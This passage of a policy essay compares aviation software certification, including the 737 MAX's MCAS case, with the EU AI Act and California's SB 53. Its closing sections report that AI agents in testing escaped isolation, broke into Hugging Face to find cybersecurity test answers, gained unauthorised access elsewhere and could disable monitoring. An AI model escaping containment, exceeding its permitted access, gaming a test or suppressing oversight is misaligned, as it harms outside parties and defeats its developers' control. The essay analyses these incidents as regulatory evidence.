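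They also examined two ways to avoid so much testing. One is to fix bugs as they appear and use the rate of improvement to predict later reliability. In an experiment they cited, one program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug, and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

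The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, then let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But the assumption of independence is much harder to defend for programmers than for power supplies, because programmers may find the same parts of a problem difficult. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicted. For very reliable software, a longer test could not establish whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which 100 years of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, even though the versions failed together hundreds of times more often than a calculation assuming independence would predict.

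In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise finds that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Flight software may well be safe enough, but no feasible test can establish that it is.

### A standard for how to write software

Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options. Regulators could relax the target to something measurable or give up on proving compliance by experiment. Regulators kept the target for the aircraft's systems and took the second option for software.

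They accept evidence about how the manufacturer developed the program in place of a measured failure rate. The main standard is DO-178, from the US standards body RTCA. It sets five levels of rigour, one for each of the four classes of failure in the earlier table and one for failures with no effect on safety. Software that could contribute to a catastrophe falls under the strictest level. Its developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, test every requirement, and show that the tests exercised the program's logic thoroughly. People who didn't write the code must carry out many of the checks.

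Meeting the top level of DO-178 does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, and the standard doesn't allow engineers to enter such a figure in their calculations. DO-178 is closer to a management-based rule, with some prescriptive parts. The FAA justifies this kind of evidence on the grounds that complex systems have too many possible states to test them all.

The one-in-a-billion target has stood since Concorde, while RTCA has replaced DO-178 three times since the early 1980s, most recently in 2011. The FAA also approves some designs case by case. *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency proposed moving frequently used approvals into its main rules for large aircraft. So the target has lasted partly because engineers and officials kept rewriting the methods for meeting it.

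The safety record of modern airliners suggests that the combination works well. It can't show how much DO-178 contributes, because the same aircraft also have backup systems, trained pilots and regular maintenance.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS responded to the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), which it read from one sensor at a time.

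A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected that, in both crashes, a false reading from one faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down.

The aircraft missed the target by a wide margin. Airlines had fewer than 400 of them, which had been in service for less than two years. Even if 400 had each flown 3,500 hours a year for two years, they would have flown 2.8 million hours in total. Two crashes in that time is a rate more than 700 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

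Yet Boeing never had to show that an MCAS fault met that limit, because it had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. That rate is acceptable for a major failure but 10,000 times too high for a catastrophic one, for which relying on a single sensor would be unacceptable however rarely it failed. With 400 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year, such a sensor would fail 12 times a year, and each time the passengers' lives could depend on the pilots.

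Boeing based its classification on the assumption, allowed by FAA guidance, that a crew would recognise this kind of fault and respond within about four seconds. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, reports that one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator test and considered the result catastrophic. Real crews also faced several alarms at once, and Boeing had not described MCAS in their manuals. On the Lion Air flight the captain countered the system more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

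Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, extending it to low speeds and raising the most it could move the tail in one step from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. After each step, MCAS could reset and move the tail again. The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the system's power over the tail among the safety issues in its review.

FAA specialists might have challenged the classification, but the agency had delegated much of the review to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by regulators from ten authorities, examined this arrangement. According to the trade publication AIN (2019), the review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's proposals properly. Insurance Journal (2019) adds that the FAA had assigned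 too few specialists, and that the panel found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA. Boeing had also failed to brief regulators adequately about the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

Enforcement after the first crash was slow. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency had reminded pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later. Regulators then grounded the MAX, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

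On this evidence, the failure was in how the target was applied rather than in the target itself, so tightening the limit to one in ten billion would have made no difference. If Boeing had classed the fault as catastrophic, the existing principles would have ruled out the design. DW also reports that the panel found the FAA had failed to apply its own rules.

But the structure of the rule contributed. Its strictest requirements apply only once someone has classified a failure as catastrophic, and the manufacturer, which has a strong financial interest in a lower class, makes the first classification. DO-178 couldn't catch the mistake either, because MCAS did what Boeing had specified, and a standard for turning specifications into code gives little protection against a bad specification.

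The repairs have mostly concerned the assumptions and the people who check them. Congress passed a law in 2020 calling for clearer documentation of failures and of the time pilots need to respond. The FAA's 2024 guidance advises manufacturers to work with pilots and human-factors specialists to verify that a crew will notice a warning and can act in time. Delegation has survived, and Werner (2026), in *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe*, reports that the FAA again trusts Boeing to certify its own planes. Some delegation is hard to avoid, since the manufacturer knows its design best and the FAA would struggle to employ enough specialists to repeat all the work.

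### Machine learning

Machine learning doesn't change the safety target, but it undermines the methods that support it. The FAA took this view in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. For systems that stop learning before they enter service, the agency expects its performance-based regulations to be adequate but considers its existing software guidance inadequate.

Traceability is difficult for neural networks. Suppose a manufacturer wants a network to find the runway in a camera image. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the lines of code that detect the runway's edges and to the requirement behind them. The network has thousands or millions of weights, and no engineer can explain which requirement a particular weight serves. Safety analysis usually begins with a list of the ways a system could fail, and that list is also hard to write for a neural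 network. Long testing can't make up for these problems, because the 3/n bound applies to neural networks as it does to other programs.

The FAA plans to start with uses where a failure would do little harm, and to agree on the evidence needed for each project. It leaves systems that keep learning in flight to research, since they may change after approval. The agency also insists on treating AI as a tool, not a crew member, so that the designer remains responsible for it. Aviation already makes limited use of machine learning. Engineers used it to develop the risk models in ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system.

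EASA is further along with formal rules. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) states that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", so manufacturers must supply additional evidence. For example, they must show that the training data represent the system's operating conditions and that someone will notice if performance declines in service. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety.

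The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that a second proposal will adapt the framework to particular areas of aviation. By September, EASA had not published its responses to the comments.

Engineers are also writing a counterpart to DO-178 for machine learning. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on the problem since 2019. In August 2025 they told an FAA meeting that they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The committee's page on EUROCAE's website, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a separate analysis of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) due in mid-2027.

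Until such a standard exists, a manufacturer can restrict what the learned part does. A simple conventional program could check each of the network's suggestions and reject any that would take the aircraft too low or too slow. The manufacturer would then need the strictest evidence mainly for that program. This works only where someone can define safe limits in advance, and a wrong suggestion within those limits would still get through.

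The hardest cases are systems that act without a pilot's supervision. In June 2026 EASA released a draft paper, open for comment until August, on "advanced automation", including operations where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). A fault that a pilot could correct may count as major, as Boeing argued for MCAS. If nobody is there to correct it, the same fault could be catastrophic, and the manufacturer would need to show that it happens less than once in a billion flight hours.

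## The EU AI Act and the arrival of general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act originally classified an AI system by what its maker intended it for, whereas aircraft regulators classify a failure by what it could do to the people aboard. The Act's approach suited software with a single use, such as ranking job applicants, but not ChatGPT, which people can use for almost any task. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the Act.

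### Purposes and duties in the 2021 draft

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) describes the Act as "future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices". It sorts AI into four groups:

- banned practices, such as social scoring by public authorities
- high-risk systems, which are either safety components of products such as medical devices, or systems for uses on a list called Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement
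- systems that must be open about what they are, including chatbots and deepfake generators
- everything else, which gets no new duties.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider has in mind. The Commission could add uses to Annex III, but only within areas the list already covered.

The duties on high-risk systems look much more durable. In the European Commission's official online text, *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which is a loose outcome-based duty. Other duties, such as those on risk management and documentation, are management-based. The Commission left the technical solutions to providers so that they could keep up with scientific progress, which is the usual argument for outcome-based rules.

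But the duties applied only to the listed uses. The Commission had chosen these uses because their risks had already appeared or seemed likely to appear "in the near future", so the list reflected what people expected of AI in 2021.

### Why ChatGPT didn't fit

Suppose a firm sells a program that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, so the program's ranking must be appropriately accurate. A recruiter then pastes the same 40 CVs into ChatGPT and asks for the best five. The applicants face much the same risk of a biased or careless ranking. But OpenAI did not design ChatGPT for recruitment, so under the 2021 draft its main duty would have been to tell users that they were talking to a machine.

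Bas, Salinas and colleagues (2024), in *The EU AI Act*, attribute the draft's mismatch with general-purpose models to its risk categories, which depended on how people apply AI and not on what it can do. The draft's definition of AI was broad enough, since it covered software that generates "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which describes ChatGPT well.

National governments had been discussing general-purpose systems since 2021, so ChatGPT did not take everyone by surprise. The European Parliament adopted its own solution in June 2023. Article 28b of its text set seven requirements for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Bas and colleagues compared these with the duties on high-risk systems and found counterparts for all except the requirement to reduce energy use and waste. That is good evidence that the original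 duties suited general-purpose models even though the classification did not.

The rules did not fit general-purpose models perfectly. A firm can measure how often a recruitment program makes mistakes, but for ChatGPT someone must first decide which of thousands of possible tasks to test. Bas and colleagues also found Article 28b vaguer than the duties it resembled. They warned that if each developer could decide what its duties involved, competition might push developers to take fewer precautions.

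Spain, which chaired the governments' negotiations in late 2023, suggested a narrower category of "high-impact" models with capabilities well above average. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published AI regulation proposal includes conformity assessment and registration requirements*. The final text's chapter on general-purpose models sets two levels of duties. All providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

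The old classification remains alongside the new chapter. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a recruitment tool takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must normally give that company information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A small software firm could then be responsible for the accuracy of a system whose training it knows little about.

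### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The Act uses a compute threshold to decide which models pose systemic risk, based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens of training text, and then by six. A model with 150 billion weights trained on 11 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × (1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

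The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the text in force in July 2026 still had the original figure.

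A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold is therefore closer to a screening test than a definition. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate the number before training begins, when nobody can fully test the model's capabilities.

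Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, and the threshold gives it a definite place to start.

### How the threshold ages

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The recent pace may well be faster.

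Suppose a capability required 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the threshold, when the Act came into force in August 2024. If the compute it requires halves every h months, then after n months it requires 4 × 10²⁵ ÷ 2^(n/h) operations. The table applies this formula to December 2026, when n is 28.

| Halving time | Compute needed in December 2026 | When the need falls to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0.08 × 10²⁵ | June 2025 |
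| 8 months | 0.35 × 10²⁵ | December 2025 |
| 14 months | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | December 2026 |

On the middle estimate, a developer could now match the 2024 model with about a third of the compute that triggers the presumption.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. The Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, and a model that only matches the best of 2024 is no longer among them. But if the 2024 model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, an equally capable model can do so in 2026, however much the leading models have improved. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points to the possible defence that society may adapt to more advanced models. That is plausible for cyberattacks, since companies can repair the software flaws that an older model can find, but it is harder to see how society would adapt to a pathogen in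 two years.

Distillation lowers the figure further. A small "student" model trained on the outputs of a large "teacher" gains much of the teacher's ability. Training a student with 20 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of the threshold, even if its teacher is well above the threshold. The Act counts the "cumulative" computation used for a model's training, which could arguably include some of the teacher's. The Commission's guidelines also treat a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger one was, but the test for a general-purpose model is easier to meet than the test for systemic risk.

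The count of training compute does not include the reasoning a model does when it is used. A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Producing each token takes roughly two operations per weight, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning from the 150-billion-weight model take about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A billion such answers would use 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold, and none of them would be training. Caputo argues that the Act's wording would have to stretch "quite far" to cover this. Caputo wrote when many people thought that gains from larger training runs were running out, but the argument holds even if those gains continue, because reasoning at the time of use can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute.

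More models are passing the threshold. When the Commission explained the threshold in 2024, it estimated that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵. In February 2025 Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶, the higher threshold that US state laws use. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

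The growing number of large models is a reason to raise the threshold, so that the AI Office can concentrate on the leaders, while the falling amount of compute needed to reach a given capability is a reason to lower it. No single number can do both, so the Act increasingly depends on the Commission's power to designate smaller models and on providers' right to contest the presumption. Both require someone to test capabilities, which is work the compute threshold was supposed to reduce. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants the US Congress to adopt a definition based on capabilities, nonetheless credits the EU with already having a relative one in its law.

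### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the AI Office and published in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk.

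Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework for finding and managing severe risks. It must look at four in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model against that level, and reports the results to the AI Office. This is mainly a management-based rule with no equivalent of the aircraft regulators' one-in-a-billion target, so two companies could follow the same steps and accept very different risks.

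The Code is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't follow it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Companies that do follow it can rely on it to show compliance until the EU has a formal technical standard. This is less protection than a full safe harbour, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that codes of practice do not create a legal presumption of compliance. An outdated code is therefore less likely to protect a company than HIPAA's list of identifiers is, but signing also gives companies less certainty.

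### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes its plan to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

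The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Agence Europe reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that 40 staff work on AI safety.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, the Office expected providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). So the voluntary Code already serves as the practical benchmark, even for companies that rejected it.

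The hardest case so far concerns models in testing. In the summer, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

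In September a Commission spokesman told companies to get their models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission's investigation of both companies became public in October. They had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office asked about external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

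Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The exemption rests on the assumption that a model can harm outsiders only after its release, which was reasonable for models that could only answer questions. But an agent with tools and a route to the internet can cause harm during testing.

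The exemption may not protect the companies completely. If a company also sells the model or a closely related one, an escape in testing is evidence about a product on the market, and the duty to assess that product's risks should cover the escape. But a company that keeps its strongest model for internal use has a better claim to the exemption, so the Act would be weakest for the model that could do the most damage.

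### Postponed duties and a new ban

The central part of the Act, its duties for high-risk AI, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Both dates are more than six years after the Commission proposed the duties.

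According to the text of the law, the European Union postponed the duties mainly because technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that will enforce the duties. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their point of contact. The delay over standards is a direct result of loose drafting. A provider cannot easily plan for an "appropriate" level of accuracy until someone specifies what that means for a recruitment program or an exam marker, and five years had not been enough to do so. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticises the longer wait for important safeguards. Postponing the duties could also have a lasting effect, because a system already on sale when they begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly.

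The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over images made with Grok, which also exposed the gap in Britain's Online Safety Act. Members of the European Parliament proposed the ban in March, legislators agreed on it in May, and it took effect on 2 December. It passed this quickly partly by luck, because the Omnibus was already going through Parliament when the scandal broke.

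One of the Parliament's lead negotiators called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That is accurate for apps made for nudification, but the test is less strict for general image generators.

| Product | May a company sell it in the EU? |
|---|---|
| An app made to undress people in photographs without their consent | No, because this is its intended purpose |
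| A general image generator that reliably does the same on request and has no adequate safeguards | No, because the result is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" |
| The same generator with up-to-date safeguards, which the company corrects when users find ways around them | Probably yes |

The ban in the second row drops the 2021 assumption that the provider's intention settles the matter. What the system can foreseeably do now also counts. The ban does not prescribe a particular safeguard. The law's introduction suggests filters, training the model to refuse, and detection of abuse, and it expects safeguards to match the state of the art. Although the ban is an addition to a list, much of its wording is outcome-based, so it should handle new image-making methods better than a ban on a particular kind of software would.

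### Why the general duties were not enough

None of the Act's existing parts was well suited to the problem this ban addresses, so the need for it does not show that general duties failed. Image generation is not a high-risk use in Annex III. The transparency rules require labels on deepfakes, but a label does little for someone whose classmates are passing around a fake nude photograph. The systemic-risk duties apply only to the most advanced general-purpose models, while a small image model trained with far less compute can produce convincing fake nudes.

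Adding nudification apps to the high-risk list would not have worked, because the accuracy requirement would have obliged providers to make the images more convincing. General duties like this one are written for products with a legitimate purpose, which providers must serve safely. When legislators object to the purpose itself, they have to prohibit it explicitly.

The case for a specific rule is weaker for general image generators. A broad duty on every provider of a generative system to prevent foreseeable serious harm could have covered Grok's images without an amendment, but the Act had no such duty outside its high-risk and systemic-risk categories. A duty that broad would have been vague, though, like the one in Britain's Online Safety Act, and the European Union gives clarity for companies as one reason for the ban.

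### Whether the Act adapted or fell behind

In the Act's favour, legislators agreed on a chapter for general-purpose models just over a year after ChatGPT's release. They wrote its main duties broadly enough for the AI Office to ask in 2026 about agents escaping from tests, which hardly anyone was discussing in 2023. They also gave the European Commission ways to update the chapter without a new law. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 independent experts who can warn the Commission about new risks. In October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on AI that improves itself. Caputo accepts that such mechanisms partly future-proof the Act.

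But the 2021 design needed a new chapter to cover general-purpose models. Legislators could add it without amending a law in force because ChatGPT arrived while they were still negotiating the text. If they had finished in early 2022, the Act would have required little more of the world's most widely used AI product than a notice telling users that it is a machine. Even the new chapter is becoming outdated. It regulates "models", and Caputo warned in early 2025 that the greater risks might come from systems and agents built on them. A model that only writes text becomes more dangerous when a company connects it to email, a bank account and a thousand copies of itself, although its training compute stays the same.

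The second case is stronger for the Act's classification rules, which needed a new chapter for ChatGPT and a new ban for image generators, and may need another change for models in testing. The duties have held up better. Parliament's first attempt to regulate foundation models reused most of them, and "appropriate" accuracy is as sensible a goal for a system built in 2026 as for one built in 2021. But this is weak evidence that the duties will last, because no company has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties and no regulator has had to decide what "appropriate" means.

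## California's frontier AI law and the Hugging Face break-in

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers the development and internal use of a model as well as its release. It lacks the exemption that may protect companies from the EU's AI Act while they test a model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in that November, but the suit relies on general laws that predate computers.

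### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Center for Data Innovation traces the compute threshold to a 2023 federal order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. California's threshold will become outdated for the same reasons as the EU's, but officials can't change it themselves. SB 53 only requires them to reassess it every year.

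The revenue term also leaves a gap, because revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's model is, even if it gives a reasonable indication of whether the company can afford a compliance department. If a startup raised $10 billion and trained a model above the threshold but hadn't sold anything yet, it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released, but it wouldn't need a safety framework.

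Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
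- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition depends on results and doesn't mention chatbots, agents or any training method, so it should fit models that work quite differently from those of 2025. One oddity is that twenty separate attacks that each did $100 million of damage would not count, although the total damage would be $2 billion.

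SB 53 doesn't prohibit catastrophic risk, however, or require a company to keep the risk below any particular level. The definition mainly determines what companies must write about. A large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use and from models that get around oversight
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessment and the role of any outside evaluators
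- regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report it. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on companies, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Even for a company just above the revenue line, the maximum penalty for one violation is only about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

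SB 53 defines risk by outcome but regulates how companies manage and disclose that risk. The closest it comes to requiring a result is holding each company to the promises in its own framework. Suppose one company promises to stop work on any model that gives measurable help to a bioweapon maker, while another promises to stop only if the help is "substantial". If both keep working on a model that gives slight but measurable help, only the first has broken the law. This gives companies a reason to promise less, though public criticism of weak frameworks may discourage them from doing so.

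A dispute in February 2026 showed that compliance can depend on how these promises are worded. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. They disagreed largely over whether the framework required the safeguards for every model with high cyber risk, or only for those that could also work alone for long periods. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

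### The bill Newsom vetoed and the laws that followed

California had nearly adopted a more outcome-based rule. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their largest models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from certain weapons, and as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from an AI acting with little supervision. It also had management-based requirements, such as a written safety protocol and yearly audits, and one prescriptive requirement, that the developer be able to shut the model down completely. But a developer that followed a weak protocol could still have broken the law, because a court could have found that it hadn't taken reasonable care.

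Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Both objections apply equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. The more important difference is that SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they manage risk but lets them decide how much care is enough.

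An expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto called this approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the problem the approach is meant to solve. If legislators act early, they may lock in precautions that don't work, but if they wait for evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence about the results, which officials can use to write better rules later. This is a good argument against fixing a detailed standard in 2025, but a weaker one against a duty of reasonable care, which courts can adapt as evidence accumulates.

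The evidence will be useful only if someone can check it, and California is still working out how. Ziosi's report lists basic choices the state faces in implementing SB 53, including which companies it should apply to, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, also co-led the earlier expert report and now works for Anthropic, so this is not an outsider's judgement on the approach, but the report states plainly how much remains undecided.

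New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act originally covered models distilled from larger ones, and it counted a model only if its training compute had cost at least $100 million. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois uses the same compute threshold as California. Sharing a threshold simplifies compliance, but a dangerous model that falls below it won't be covered in any of the three states.

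### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. The models exploited a software vulnerability to reach the internet, according to a letter to the company published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

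About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigation concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It found they accessed five customer datasets but did not affect the company's other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

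The lack of supervision is more worrying than the damage. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including code databases and a foreign government's health records, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. The company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

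OpenAI said in August that it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It has since described plans for more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

### Why the break-in may not have been a reportable incident

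SB 53 almost certainly applied to OpenAI, which has far more than $500 million in revenue and trains some of the world's largest models. It is much less clear that the company had to report the break-in. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured | No, on the published facts |
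| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No, because the damage was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | OpenAI lost control, but the published accounts describe no injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception | Arguable |

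The fourth kind is the closest match. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, so the exception for deliberate tests of deception probably doesn't apply. But exploiting a software flaw is not obviously the same as deceiving the developer, and someone would also have to show that the episode revealed a higher catastrophic risk. A later discovery fits the wording better. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

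The break-in's effects were far from catastrophic. Even if the clean-up had cost Hugging Face $10 million, that would be 1% of the damage threshold. But the agents' conduct was of the type covered by the definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. If they had entered a hospital network with as little supervision, they could have done far more harm. A regulator would want a report because nobody can tell from five datasets how likely that was.

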